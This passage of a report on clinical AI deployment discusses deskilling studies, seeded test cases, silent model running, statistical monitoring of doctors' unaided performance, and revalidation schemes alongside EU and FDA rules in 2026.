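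In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) did test people without AI afterwards. They analysed results from 704 UK adults who practised fractions and then solved six problems alone. Most participants had an assistant that gave hints by default and complete answers only on request. After each practice problem, some of them received feedback on how they had used the assistant, what this meant for their practice and what to watch for in their own understanding. Others earned ten points for a correct answer reached alone or with general guidance, but only one if they had asked for the complete answer.

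| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the answer | Later problems solved alone |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with feedback and points | 10% | 64% |

The feedback raised the odds of solving a later problem by about half (odds ratio 1.51, 95% confidence interval 0.98 to 2.33). The result is significant in the one-sided test the researchers had planned, but the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect. The feedback seems to have worked by breaking the habit of asking for complete answers. After asking for one, people asked for the next one 56% of the time with feedback and 70% without it. The points made people use the assistant less overall but did not improve their later results.

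Despite its title, the experiment provides little evidence about deskilling. The group with ordinary AI did not do significantly worse than the group without AI, so there may have been no loss for the feedback to prevent. The final problems also came in the same session, so they could not show whether skills decline over time. A hospital could still try the idea cheaply, for instance by telling radiologists how often they change a correct reading after seeing the software's marks.

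The form of the advice may matter too. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people chose exercises with AI advice. Participants did better on their own immediately afterwards when the advice explained why one option was better than another (a contrastive explanation) than when it explained only the AI's choice.

### Seeded test cases

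People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare. Airports face this problem because screeners almost never see a real bomb. Many therefore use threat image projection, which inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags and then tells the screener that the threat was not real. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes an EU regulation under which screeners at many airports who miss too many of these images must retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

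Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested seeding with 102 students who looked for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the 250 ordinary displays contained a T. When the researchers added 50 displays with known answers and feedback, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms remained rare. The students had 20% more displays to search and spent about 8% longer on each ordinary display without a T.

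In further experiments, the students searched for two letters, and seeding helped them mainly with the letter that appeared more often in the seeded displays. The benefit seemed to come from making the target feel more common, not from the feedback. If this carries over to radiology, seeding obvious tumours would do little to help doctors find subtle ones. The students did not use AI and the researchers did not test them months later, so the experiments concern attention more than lasting skill.

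Seeded images also have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images from an airport where screeners detected 88% of them. After adjusting for how the researchers had chosen the images, 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. Screeners who recognise a fake by its flaws will score well even if they are not good at finding weapons. Radiologists might similarly recognise an old mammogram because it looks like it came from an earlier scanner.

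In breast screening, adding one image of a known cancer per 100 images would more than double the share that show cancer. The hospital would have to keep the added images out of patients' records. It could also attach wrong AI advice to archived images to measure over-reliance, but doing this with live patients would be dangerous. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends training doctors with deliberately wrong advice, but does not report a trial of it.

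### Recurrent training

Airlines bring pilots back to the simulator at regular intervals to practise emergencies they may never meet in service. Airport screeners also have recurrent computer-based training, which international rules require. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* cites several studies which found that screeners need this training to keep their detection performance high. These studies are the best evidence that any of the measures here preserves a professional skill over time. Screeners train on images with known answers, which radiologists could also do, but the studies did not test whether training offsets the effect of working with AI.

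Recurrent training can preserve only the skills it covers. The Boeing 747 pilots in Casner and colleagues' study worked for airlines that had to retrain and check them regularly, yet all but one made errors when navigating by radio beacon, a skill none of them still practised. A hospital therefore has to decide what its doctors might need to do without AI. Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, raised this question at a conference reported by Tanner, saying that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable."

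Trials also haven't established how often doctors who work with AI should train. In Tatel and Ackerman's meta-analysis, people lost half of their gains in accuracy after 6.5 months without practice, which suggests training a newly learned skill at least twice a year. Doctors who have used a skill for decades may need to train less often.

### Running the model silently

A hospital can check a model without affecting care by running it on real patients and hiding its output from doctors. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* reports that many sources recommend such a silent phase before launch, partly to provide a baseline for later evaluation. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* explains that this phase tests whether the necessary data arrive reliably and whether the number of alerts is manageable. It can't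 show how doctors would respond to the output, because that requires a study in which they see it.

Silent running also avoids the bias described earlier, in which successful treatment makes a model look worse, because nobody can act on a hidden prediction. This makes it useful after launch too. If doctors work without AI on some days, the hospital can run the model silently on the same patients and measure how well the doctors and the model each do without influence from the other. Before an update, the hospital can run the old and new versions side by side and count the new errors.

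The drawback is that the hidden output may contain something the doctor has missed. With scans, the hospital can reveal the output once the doctor has signed the report. Treatment then depends partly on the model again, but the hospital still has both independent answers.

Few hospitals seem to have published their monitoring methods. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, screened more than 13,000 publications and found 39 that described a specific method. Only nine of these indicated that anyone had tested or used the method in a clinic, not counting silent running. Measures of accuracy were the most common, but the publications gave few arguments for choosing one measure over another.

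### How many cases a comparison needs

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether the unaided ADR has fallen from 28% to 22%, roughly the change in the Polish study. The usual formula for the number of procedures needed in each period is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% test and 0.84 to 80% power. With *p*₁ = 0.28 and *p*₂ = 0.22, the result is about 810 procedures in each period. The formula treats procedures by the same doctor as independent, so the real number may be higher.

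An endoscopist who does 300 unaided colonoscopies a year would need 2.7 years for each period. A comparison of one year with the next would detect the fall only about 40% of the time. Pooling the results of several endoscopists helps if they have all changed, but can hide a decline in a few of them:

| Who has become six points worse | Procedures needed in each period | Time needed for each period |
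|---|---|---|
| One endoscopist, analysed alone | 810 | 2.7 years |
| All ten in a pooled group | 810 | About 3 months |
| Three of ten in a pooled group | About 9,600 | 3.2 years |

In the last row, the group's average falls by only 1.8 points, which takes far more data to detect. The periods in the table apply only if the endoscopists do every procedure without AI. If they switch the AI off for only one procedure in ten, each period is ten times as long.

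When a disease is rare, testing radiologists on selected cases is much more efficient than tracking their routine screening. To detect a fall in a radiologist's sensitivity from 80% to 70%, a hospital needs about 290 cancers in each period, which would mean routinely screening about 36,000 women. A test set can use known cancers, mixed with healthy images so that the hospital can distinguish lost skill from greater caution about flagging images. If the radiologist reads the same images both times, about 155 cancers may be enough, assuming that their answers change from right to wrong on 15% of the cancers and from wrong to right on 5%. The tests need to be far enough apart for the radiologist to forget individual images.

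### Control charts and labelled samples

A hospital that repeats a test at the 5% significance level every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing changes. Control charts are designed for repeated checks. The simplest kind plots each month's result and raises an alarm when it falls outside fixed limits, usually three standard errors from the expected value. For ten endoscopists who together do 250 unaided procedures a month, with an expected ADR of 28%, the limits would be 19.5% and 36.5%. If the ADR really fell to 22%, most monthly results would still be within the limits, and the chart would take about six months on average to raise an alarm.

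A CUSUM chart, as used in the Japanese colonoscopy study, would detect this fall in about three months at the same rate of false alarms, because it adds up small shortfalls over time. For a single endoscopist with 300 procedures a year, a chart set to give a false alarm about once in 20 years would take a little over a year to detect the fall, provided the hospital knew the endoscopist's normal rate precisely. With 30 such endoscopists, there would be a false alarm about every eight months. After an alarm, the hospital should therefore check whether the patients have changed before it blames the doctor.

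Dolin and colleagues cite researchers who used CUSUM charts to track the inputs of medical AI systems without needing diagnoses. These charts can give an early warning, but as with the label-free alarms described earlier, a change in inputs doesn't mean that accuracy has fallen. To check accuracy, the hospital needs correct answers for a sample of recent cases. Dolin and colleagues recommend testing whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerated margin. In the ADR example, showing that a six-point fall exceeds a three-point margin would require about four times as many procedures as showing that there has been any fall.

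If the hospital knows that a model used to be 90% accurate, it can detect a fall to 85% with about 320 randomly chosen cases. In breast screening, however, only two or three of 320 women would have cancer, so the hospital would learn almost nothing about missed cancers. It would need to add a test set or wait for interval cancers to appear.

Collecting labelled samples can take little effort when a doctor can supply the answer. For AI systems that write clinical notes, *Beyond Time Saved* proposes that doctors write a brief version of about one note in 20 before they look at the AI's. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would write one such note daily, and over 220 working days would have an 89% chance of catching at least one example of an error that occurs in 1% of notes. The doctor also gets a little practice in writing notes unaided.

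### When to recalibrate, retrain or withdraw a model

The right response depends on what has gone wrong. If the model still ranks patients well but its risk estimates are too high or too low, recalibration can correct them without retraining. Rotalinti and colleagues recommend new decision thresholds for the mammography system whose recall rate tripled after a scanner update. If the ranking has deteriorated, adjusting thresholds won't restore it, and the developer has to retrain or replace the model. As described earlier, retraining can introduce new errors, and the old model may have influenced the data used for it.

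A hospital should consider withdrawing a model when doctors do worse with it than they would without it. A fall in the model's accuracy alone does not show this, because doctors may catch the additional errors. If the doctors have lost skill and would do even worse without the model, it is not safe to withdraw it at once. They would first need training, or help from colleagues who can still do the work.

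*A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* suggests a trigger based on workload. If a model's alerts keep increasing without a matching increase in action, the hospital should adjust the model, change the workflow or consider removing the model. It is best to choose such triggers before launch, because people may try to explain away bad results afterwards.

### Why monitoring has to include the team

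*MDEF-AI* points out that two hospitals can use equally accurate models and get different results because their doctors respond to the advice differently. In the first ten cases of the heart sound experiment, the AI was right 90% of the time and the participants only 81%, so monitoring the AI alone would have shown no problem. Later, when the AI got worse, the participants were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than in their initial answers, so comparing them only with the AI would have made the team look successful.

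The hospital therefore needs the linked records of advice, decisions and outcomes described earlier. *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* also recommends comparing how often different groups override the AI. A senior specialist who rejects most alerts may be responding to poor alerts, while a junior doctor who accepts most of them may need training. Override rates can help the hospital decide where to investigate, but it needs the correct answers to judge whether either doctor is right.

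### A scheme for revalidation

The scheme in the table combines the evidence on data shift, model updates, reliance and skill. It links each change to the claim it puts in doubt and to a test that could restore confidence in that claim. Nobody has tested the scheme as a whole.

| What has changed | Claim in doubt | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Patients, scanners or disease prevalence | The model is accurate, and its risks are correct | Recent labelled cases, with separate results for important subgroups, then a check of the team's decisions |
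| The definition of the disease | The model is accurate | A sample of cases relabelled under the new definition |
| The model or its threshold | The model is accurate, and the team outperforms unaided doctors | Silent running of both versions, then a reading test that includes the new version's errors |
| Doctors' habits after long use | The team outperforms unaided doctors | Archived cases with right and wrong advice, scored separately |
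| Doctors' unaided skill | Doctors can take over, and adoption improved their decisions | The unaided test they took before adoption, repeated alongside a comparison group without AI |
| Staff, such as new trainees | The team result applies to these people | The same tests with and without AI for the new group |
| Treatment after diagnosis | Patients benefit | New outcome data with a comparison group, ideally from a randomised trial |

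A hospital can repeat only the parts of its validation study that a change could affect. After installing a new scanner, for example, it would check the model first, because the scanner does not change doctors' skills. Doctors' habits and unaided skills can change without an identifiable date, so the hospital has to test them on a regular schedule. Testing once a year is a reasonable starting point, but no study supports a particular interval.

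In the breast screening programme from the first section, the radiologists would have to take the first unaided test in 2026, before the software arrives. The hospital should also reserve a second, similar set of images for 2029, in case the radiologists remember the first.

Even a full set of tests can't reproduce the original trial. Testing on archived cases doesn't show how radiologists work under time pressure, and good performance doesn't establish that fewer women die.

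### What regulators and hospitals do in 2026

In the United States, the FDA's guidelines for medical software emphasise prospective, statistically valid monitoring of real-world performance, according to Dolin and colleagues. Andersen and colleagues found in 2024 that the FDA and other public bodies stressed the importance of monitoring but gave little or no guidance on specific methods. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in practice. The request, which created no new duties, covered data sources, the triggers for a response and how people interact with the devices.

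The EU's AI Act goes further for high-risk systems. As adopted in 2024, it requires providers to have a post-market monitoring plan and to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life. They must also design the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias and override its output. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

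These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that they had been postponed to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The later date should apply to most medical devices.

Some hospitals are acting without waiting for regulators. *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals are introducing safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. These safeguards may be sensible, but their adoption is not evidence that they work.

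The human-oversight duties in the AI Act don't expressly require anyone to measure doctors' unaided performance or how often they accept wrong advice. A hospital might try to meet these duties with a training course and a named supervisor. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than individual doctors to detect malfunctions, because they can follow results across many patients. In their experiment, the AI's last ten answers were all wrong, but 30 of the 48 participants did not report a decline in its reliability even when asked about changes.
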